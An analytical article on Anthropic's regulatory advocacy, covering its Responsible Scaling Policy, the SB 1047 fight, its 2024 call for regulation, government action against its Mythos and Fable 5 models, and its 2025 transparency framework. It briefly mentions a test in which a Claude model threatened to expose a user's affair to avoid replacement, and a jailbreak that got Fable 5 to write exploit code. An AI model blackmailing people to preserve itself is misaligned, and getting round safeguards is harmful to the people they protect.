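# Anthropic's "case for targeted regulation" and its frontier AI transparency framework

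## Anthropic and AI regulation before October 2024

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that builds some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the assistant Claude. In October 2024 it published *The case for targeted regulation*, an essay asking governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months. In July 2025 it published a two-page outline of a law that would require the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and a summary of their test results. Both documents drew on Anthropic's experience with the safety rules it wrote for itself in 2023 and with the bitter fight in 2024 over the California bill SB 1047.

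A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such a model contributes to mass death, injury or damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or escaping its developer's control. The amount of harm that counts as catastrophic varies. In the first version of its own rules, Anthropic (2023) meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million, hundreds of times lower.

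A safety framework is a developer's written policy for testing its models for catastrophic risks and responding to those risks. Developers publish a system card, or model card, with a new model to summarise the tests, findings and safeguards. Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. It matters here because Congress had stalled on AI while states were drafting their own bills. A federal statute could set one national standard, but it could also override stricter state rules and put little in their place.

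### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Nobody knew when models would become dangerous, so the company risked adding heavy safeguards too early, which would waste money and delay useful work, or too late to prevent a disaster. Anthropic therefore made a conditional promise, which it calls an "if-then" structure. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain stronger protections in place before it goes further.

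The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for models that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to give an attacker much help. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. Each level from ASL-2 upwards required measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and misuse by people with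 access to the model. Anthropic committed to pausing if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It distinguished more clearly between "capability thresholds", the abilities that trigger a change in protections, and "required safeguards", the protections Anthropic must then put in place. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must apply two ASL-3 standards: defences that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the capability, and security strong enough to keep non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

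Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if it had four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar gains had accumulated. Anthropic then tested the model comprehensively and had to show that it was unlikely to reach any threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it would treat the model as having reached the threshold, upgrade the safeguards, and test again to make sure that ASL-4 measures were unnecessary. Another threshold covered models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI development. The company set no threshold for cyberattacks but committed to keep assessing the danger.

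All of this depended on Anthropic's good faith. The company chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results. It could also rewrite the policy, and later did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the notes on safety levels in an appendix. No rival had to make the same promises. In the October essay, Anthropic called such policies a prototype for regulation. By then, California's legislature had already tried to write a similar law.

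### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to very large models. The text that both houses passed on 28 and 29 August covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

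Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal in a person. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury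 or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

The version before the legislature in July was stricter. It would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended". It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes on its list, and said that it might or might not if the legislature made only some of them.

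Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building models, it argued, could easily mandate the wrong precautions. Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be truthful about it, but could choose its contents. If a catastrophe then happened and defects in the protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic wrote in the letter that courts rightly do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on its machine, because the maker could not have prevented it. But an AI model can in principle learn to refuse,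 so Anthropic argued that its developer has a duty to look into such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

The argument about ignorance is good, but the case for deterrence is weaker. Liability deters a company only if the company believes a disaster might happen and has the money to pay for the damage. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that honest sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but a disaster would harm other people too.

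Wiener amended the bill on 15 August and said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic got roughly half of what it had asked for. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* summarizes the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill.

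| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing state agency inherited some of its powers and gained the power to issue binding rules for auditors |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | In part: the main penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill |
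| Let the quality of a protocol count in deciding whether a developer took "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove customer checks by cloud computing providers | No |
| Allow 15 days, in place of 72 hours, for incident reports | No |
| Confine whistleblower rules to direct employees | No, though contractors' own duties became lighter |

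The amended bill was more lenient than Anthropic had wanted toward developers that lied about their protocols. Anthropic would have let the state act against them even if no harm occurred. Under the final text, the state could seek a court order over such a lie, but it could seek the penalty tied to training costs only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). The company welcomed the duty to publish a protocol and be honest about it, as well as the clearer liability, and expected both to encourage research on reducing risk. It was still concerned about the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill,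 but the press took the letter as support, which was reasonable given the positions of other companies. Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously backed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and size. Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California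 could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only law might well be justified.

These reasons conflict, because a law that covered small models would burden far more companies, including the start-ups whose freedom to innovate Newsom wanted to protect. He also gave the size threshold more weight than the bill did. The threshold determined which developers had to carry out an assessment, but whether they could then release a model depended on the risk of critical harm.

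### Two accounts of Anthropic's part

Many AI safety advocates were angry with Anthropic afterwards. Some thought it had weakened the bill, or had come around to it too late, a week before the Assembly vote, and with too many reservations. The harshest critics accuse the company of trying to kill the bill, and attribute its relatively good conduct to pressure from its own staff.

The first charge is largely true. Anthropic asked in writing for the removal of the Frontier Model Division and of most enforcement before harm occurs. The legislature removed the division and much of that enforcement, though other companies and open-source developers had also been pressing for changes. It is less clear whether the bill lost anything vital. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were more about optics than substance.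 The letters do not support the charge of sabotage well. Anthropic set a long list of conditions, which can be a polite way of saying no, but it came out mildly in favour of the bill after the legislature met only about half of them.

In August 2024, Anthropic praised SB 1047 for letting each developer decide the details of its protocol. But when Anthropic endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, the following year, it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier attempt.

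Amodei gave his own version in December 2026, in a long post on X. He was replying to Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who had written that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 published a full translation of the post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). In the post, Amodei recalls reaching two conclusions early in the 2024 fight over the bill. The first was that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and Anthropic did not yet count as large. The second was that the large companies detested this bill far more than they detest legislation in general. He is fairly sure the original text never had a chance of becoming law.

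So Amodei looked for a compromise. By his account, he spent many hours a day on the bill for some weeks. He drafted several alternative structures, discussed them with the bill's backers, and wrote most of the letter proposing the amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He still called the governor to restate Anthropic's position. He in turn criticizes safety advocates, arguing that they unintentionally helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped the politics of the next two years by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media.

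Amodei's account is a recollection from two years later, given in his own defence, and its central claim is about a version of the bill that never reached the governor. No large company became neutral, and Newsom vetoed the bill, which fits his account but fits equally well with the critics' complaint that Anthropic traded away real provisions and got nothing for them. Which reading is more plausible depends largely on how far one believes Newsom's veto message. His main objection was to a threshold based on size, which Anthropic had accepted and had even wanted the state to be able to raise. If he meant what he wrote, neither the July amendments nor any company's neutrality was relevant to his decision. Amodei's explanation holds only if industry opposition, which the message does not mention, influenced the governor.

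## The October 2024 essay calling for rules within eighteen months

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The essay called for governments to make rules within eighteen months, or by the end of April 2026.

Anthropic argued that AI models were improving quickly at coding, mathematics and science, and that people who attack computer networks or build weapons need the same skills. Models would therefore become more dangerous as they became more useful, whatever their developers intended. Governments that delayed risked "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress and still failed to prevent disasters. Anthropic offered no evidence for this last claim, which is a political forecast.

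Anthropic did not explain why it chose eighteen months. About a year earlier, it had warned that frontier models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years, roughly between late 2025 and late 2026. The deadline, around April 2026, falls in the middle of that period.

### The evidence on capabilities

Most of the evidence came from two tests. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. Claude 2 solved 1.96 per cent of the problems in October 2023, the coding agent Devin 13.5 per cent in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 per cent in October 2024. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote to be hard even for other specialists. On its hardest section, the best score rose from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 77.3 per cent in September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. Human experts score 81.2 per cent.

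Anthropic also cited tests by the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), in which several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs. Anthropic's own red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, had found that current models could already help with a broad range of cyberattack tasks, though the essay gave no figures for this.

The scores are strong evidence that models were improving fast, but the two SWE-bench figures overstate the speed because they come from different tests. The 1.96 per cent is from the original test, and the 49 per cent is from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that human reviewers had checked for fairness.

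Scores on SWE-bench and GPQA are much weaker evidence of danger. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair known faults, which is only part of what an attacker does. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they worried most about a later model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and chain these into complete attacks, which SWE-bench does not measure. GPQA tests for correct answers, but a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

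A better measure is "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with a search engine and existing software. Anthropic conceded that the uplift on CBRN weapons was "still relatively small", but said it was growing rapidly. It published no numbers for either claim. The essay therefore based its warning on a trend, and readers had to judge whether that trend would continue.

### The three elements

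Anthropic drew three requirements for a good law from its experience with the RSP. The first was transparency. Nobody outside a company could check whether it was following its safety framework, or what its tests had found. Anthropic wanted developers to publish their frameworks, including the capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers, along with risk evaluations for every new generation of models. It also wanted "some mechanism" to verify what they published, but did not choose one. An outside auditor, a government inspector and a fine for false statements would all qualify, but they differ greatly in cost and intrusiveness. Anthropic had complained about SB 1047's audit rules two months earlier.

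Publishing a framework would not be enough, because a company could announce weak precautions and follow them exactly. Anthropic therefore also wanted the law to encourage good precautions, and suggested several ways to do so. Regulators could name the threats that every framework must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to the companies. They could set standards for the frameworks. Or they could question companies, compare their frameworks, and hold accountable any company that fell obviously below best practice. Anthropic also mentioned indirect incentives without naming any, though the liability rule from its July letter would be one.

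Comparing frameworks would do little more than embarrass companies publicly, whereas setting standards would give a regulator a power that Anthropic had said in July no agency yet knew how to use. The company said it was uncertain which option was best and insisted only that the mechanism be flexible.

Anthropic's remaining requirement was that the law be simple and narrow, because it feared that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit efforts to prevent catastrophes. This was partly a political judgement, and a reasonable one a month after the veto of SB 1047.

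The essay lacked the detail a legislator would need to draft a bill. It did not specify which companies the law should cover, who should enforce it, what the penalties should be, or what should happen if a developer's tests showed a model to be too dangerous to release. Anthropic presented this vagueness as pragmatism, saying it was "not wedded" to any approach and wanted one that enough people could support.

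In the questions and answers at the end of the essay, Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would be uniform, could draw on federal expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would help the United States negotiate with other countries. But it doubted that Congress would act in time, so it wanted states to pass laws as a backstop, which a later federal law could override.

Anthropic wanted to regulate models rather than their uses. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the same chatbot can summarise a contract or help plan an attack, so a rule for each use would make little sense. It accepted that distinguishing between uses makes more sense for products that businesses build on top of a model. It also gave the practical reason that base models are the easiest thing to track, because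 training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

Anthropic wanted the law to treat open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, like any others unless tests showed a difference in risk. Even if it applied equally to all developers, a rule requiring lasting protection against misuse would be much harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they cannot withdraw published weights or watch how people use them, and users can train the safeguards away. Anthropic said the law should encourage these developers to address such risks but did not explain how they could.

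### Responses

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, welcomed the essay but regretted the loss of SB 1047, whose protocols, risk assessments and audits covered most of what Anthropic was now asking for. The bill had passed both houses of the legislature, though Anthropic wrote that it had failed to win over "a critical mass of stakeholders".

The writer Rohit Krishnan objected to the argument for regulating models, saying that computers are general-purpose products too, yet nobody concludes that the law should regulate computers instead of what people do with them. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2023), had made a similar point. He said the technology does not need regulation any more than databases or transistors do, and that limits based on a model's size would become outdated.

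Krishnan is right that generality alone proves nothing. Anthropic needs a further premise, such as the one in its July letter that a model, unlike a laptop, can learn to refuse. A model may also supply expertise that its user lacks. Whether that justifies a special law depends on how much expertise it adds, and the essay was weakest on this question of uplift. Chollet's doubt about size limits has held up fairly well, since much smaller models can now do what only the largest could do in 2024.

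Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who hosts the podcast AXRP, preferred liability and insurance. He had interviewed a law professor who proposed a form of liability in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Ordinary liability fails for the worst disasters because they would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. Weil's proposal, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is to punish near misses. If an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. For example, if an incident did $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the company would pay for the actual damage plus $1 billion, the expected loss from the larger disaster.

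This would give companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of. But it works only if warning incidents come before the catastrophe, and a court would need some basis for the "one in a thousand" figure. Insurance does not avoid the problem, since Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that it is unlikely to work without liability because a company that will never have to pay has little to insure. Filan's preference is also less of an alternative to Anthropic's than it looks, because a court judging a near miss would want the records that a transparency law creates.

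### The charge of regulatory capture

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the essay regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one firm in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. He had been saying this about AI since at least July 2023, when he compared the large companies that asked for regulation to bootleggers, who profited when sincere reformers got alcohol banned (Confino, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, 2023).

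In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a short essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, as Axios reported in *New AI battle* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

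Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes the long statement Amodei then issued, which affirmed, among other things, that the company supported AI start-ups. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei also aligned himself with Vance and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic.

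The argument flared up again in August 2026, by which time Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks, who had left the White House, repeated the capture charge. Amodei replied to Baker in a post on X. Anthropic, he wrote, tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks then wrote that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. (The DMV is the office where Americans queue for driving licences.)

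Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He noted that restaurants face plenty of regulation, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is somewhat weak, since far more people can afford to open a restaurant than to train a frontier model. But this also weakens Sacks's case, because the cost of computing power keeps small firms from building frontier models with or without regulation.

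Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside, and the venture capitalists who accuse it have a financial interest in start-ups. The likely effects of the rules are easier to assess. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were also building frontier models in 2024, all opposed SB 1047, which suggests they didn't expect such rules to protect them.

Anthropic could still have gained from such a law. It already had a safety framework and a team to run the tests, so complying with a law based on its own policy would have cost Anthropic less than it cost rivals. It also sold access to closed models, and lasting safeguards are harder for open-weight developers to provide. These advantages are small when a law requires only published policies and test results. They would grow if a company needed approval before each release, so the charge applies more strongly to Anthropic's 2026 position than to the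 essay Andreessen attacked.

### What had happened by April 2026

The essay's forecast about cyberattacks came true about three weeks before its eighteen months ran out. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and agencies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits for such flaws. Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

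Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound formidable, so the British tests matter more. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending that network, so the result did not show what the model could do against a well-guarded one.

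Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their better points, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but was released with far less alarm. This counts against the idea that Mythos was unique, but it supports the essay's forecast, because Anthropic had predicted that frontier models in general would become dangerous. The institute's estimates of the pace of progress also support the forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

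In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risks were real and present, but said only that biological risks "may soon follow".

Governments mostly missed the deadline. A few states had passed transparency laws, but Congress had not. Only Anthropic's decision kept Mythos Preview from the public. Around the day the eighteen months ran out, news broke that the White House had asked the company not to give more customers access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal power to insist and no threshold for deciding when to ask. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

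Amodei gives a reason to doubt that the essay's rules would have been good ones, even if governments had adopted them on time. In Anthropic's experience with its own RSP, he wrote, requirements that hardly mattered could end up taking 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were left out. A company can fix such mistakes in its own policy much more easily than a legislature can fix them in a statute. This is a reason to prefer a law requiring developers to disclose what they do over the essay's suggestion that regulators specify what a safety framework must contain.

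### The June 2026 takedown

The government's next intervention was much blunter. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

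The department did not publish its order. It acted because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The two sides disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that it helped make a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find.

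Anthropic's account has some gaps. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but added that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did very little to limit access to this capability. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

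The legal basis was probably export control law, which lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that, without broader safety rules, private one-off orders may be the only tool the department has.

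The order looks much like the regulation Anthropic warned about in 2024. It was hasty and secret, targeted one company over an ability that others shared, and disrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users. Even Anthropic's opponents disliked it. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) blame the company for stirring up panic, but they call the order arbitrary and ask Congress for a proper statute. They also suspect the order might eventually suit Anthropic, because the government has set a precedent for licensing models.

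Delay may not be the main cause, because the administration had already been fighting Anthropic for months. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Others said in the article that a company that keeps describing its product as dangerous should expect a government to believe it.

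The essay's proposals would not have prevented the takedown either. Published frameworks and test results would have given officials better information, but they already had a good deal. Anthropic says the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. There was no legal standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to stay on sale, and no procedure for the company to contest the decision. Anthropic had not asked for either in October 2024. It first called for a power to block models, with protection against arbitrary use, in 2026. Amodei's essay making that case appeared only days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

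## The July 2025 transparency framework, provision by provision

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Anthropic had wanted state laws as a backstop in case Congress did nothing, and the moratorium would have blocked those laws without putting a federal law in their place. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the moratorium. Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, and David Sacks and Michael Kratsios pushed for it from the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

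Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years, as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He sympathised with the wish to avoid a patchwork of state rules but wanted Congress and the White House to write a national transparency standard. Under his proposal, states could pass narrow transparency laws until the national standard superseded them. As an example of what the public could learn, he described a test in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to reveal a user's affair after being told that a newer model would replace it. Anthropic published such results voluntarily, and he wanted the law to require every large developer to do the same.

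Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that has sponsored several state AI safety bills, was also willing to let a strong federal law override state laws. In *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, he objected that a moratorium alone would remove the leverage that gets AI companies to negotiate.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise with Cruz. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) explains that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and worried about popular internet grants that the provision put at risk. Amodei's article therefore probably did not decide the vote. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

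Three days later Anthropic published its alternative as an announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and a two-page outline of a law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Anthropic offered it for adoption at the federal, state or international level. The outline has no clause on preemption, so a state could adopt it unchanged, but Congress would still have to decide what happened to state laws.

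### Which companies and which risks

The law would apply only to companies developing frontier models. A legislature would identify them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue and spending on research and development (R&D). The outline has no figures, but in the announcement Anthropic gave examples it had discussed internally: annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending. It invited start-ups to suggest numbers and wanted the thresholds reviewed periodically.

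Which developers the framework covers depends on how a legislature combines these measures. Anthropic wrote in the outline that the exemption for small firms could rest on either revenue or R&D spending. A new laboratory that spent $2 billion a year of its investors' money on research but had nothing to sell would easily pass the R&D threshold, but a legislature that chose revenue would exempt it, however dangerous its models. Including evaluation performance partly addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models, but a small company that built one would still be exempt.

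Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as threats from CBRN weapons and from models that do "significant harm" by acting on their own, against the wishes of their developers and users. It did not say how much harm is significant, whereas SB 1047 had set a $500 million threshold for some harms.

Cyberattacks are a striking omission. If a criminal tells a model to break into a hospital's network and the model obeys, it is doing what its user intended, so the attack fits neither of the framework's two classes of risk. Anthropic had made cyberattacks a large part of its case for regulation nine months earlier. The omission matches Anthropic's own policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still had no threshold for cyberattacks. In the announcement, which is a little more open than the outline, Anthropic wrote that a developer's policy "must include" the two classes,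 which would let a legislature add a third.

### What a company would have to write and publish

Before deploying a frontier model, a company would have to adopt and follow a Secure Development Framework (SDF), Anthropic's new name for a safety framework. The SDF would have to do at least seven things:

1. identify the models it applies to;
2. describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability evaluations and mitigations;
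3. address the process for changing the SDF;
4. name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for it;
5. describe how employees can raise concerns, and how the company protects them from retaliation;
6. require the company to confirm separately, before deployment, that it has put the SDF into practice;
7. provide for keeping copies of the SDF and its updates for at least five years.

Only the second item concerns safety directly, and it requires a description but sets no minimum standard. In the October essay, Anthropic wanted companies to publish the capability thresholds that trigger each safeguard. The outline does not mention thresholds, so an SDF could list tests and safeguards without committing the company to a particular response to a bad result. The record-keeping rule is also narrow, because it would preserve old versions of the promises but not the test results that an investigator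 would need to compare with them.

The company would publish its SDF on its website. With each new model, or each substantial new capability in an existing one, it would publish a system card summarising the tests, the results and the mitigations that the SDF required. It would also publicly certify that it was complying with the SDF, a step Anthropic called self-certification.

Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. They would have to briefly identify each redaction and justify it. This is better than silent omission, but because no official would routinely receive the full text, readers would have to take the justification on trust. "Confidential business information" is also broad enough that a company could stretch it to cover an embarrassing test result.

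### Enforcement

Anthropic wanted to ban "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance with an SDF. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a right to cure would give companies 30 days to correct a violation and avoid a penalty. The outline sets no minimum or maximum penalty.

Anthropic explained in the announcement that the ban on lying would also help protect whistleblowers. Existing laws protect whistleblowers who report illegal conduct, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise may not have done anything illegal. Once lying about an SDF is an offence, an employee who exposes the lie can claim that protection. This is valuable because employees are most likely to know that a test never took place.

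### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a developer adopts a weak SDF that promises to give each model one multiple-choice quiz about pathogens and to add safeguards only if the model gets every answer right. The developer runs the quiz, publishes the score and certifies compliance. It has probably complied with the law. An attorney general might argue that this does nothing to mitigate "unreasonable" risks, the outline's word, but would have no standard by which to prove it. Researchers and journalists could read the SDF and criticize it, and customers might care. The liability rule in Anthropic's July 2024 letter would have given the developer a stronger reason to improve the SDF, but Anthropic left it out of the 2025 framework.

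If another developer skips a promised test and certifies compliance anyway, it breaks the law twice, by not following its SDF and by lying about it. A careful reader might notice that the results are missing from the system card, or a whistleblower might come forward, but no inspector would be checking. Anthropic also did not exclude deliberate lies from the right to cure. If the developer can run the test after being caught, correct its certificate and pay nothing, it risks little by lying. A legislature would do well to limit the right to honest mistakes.

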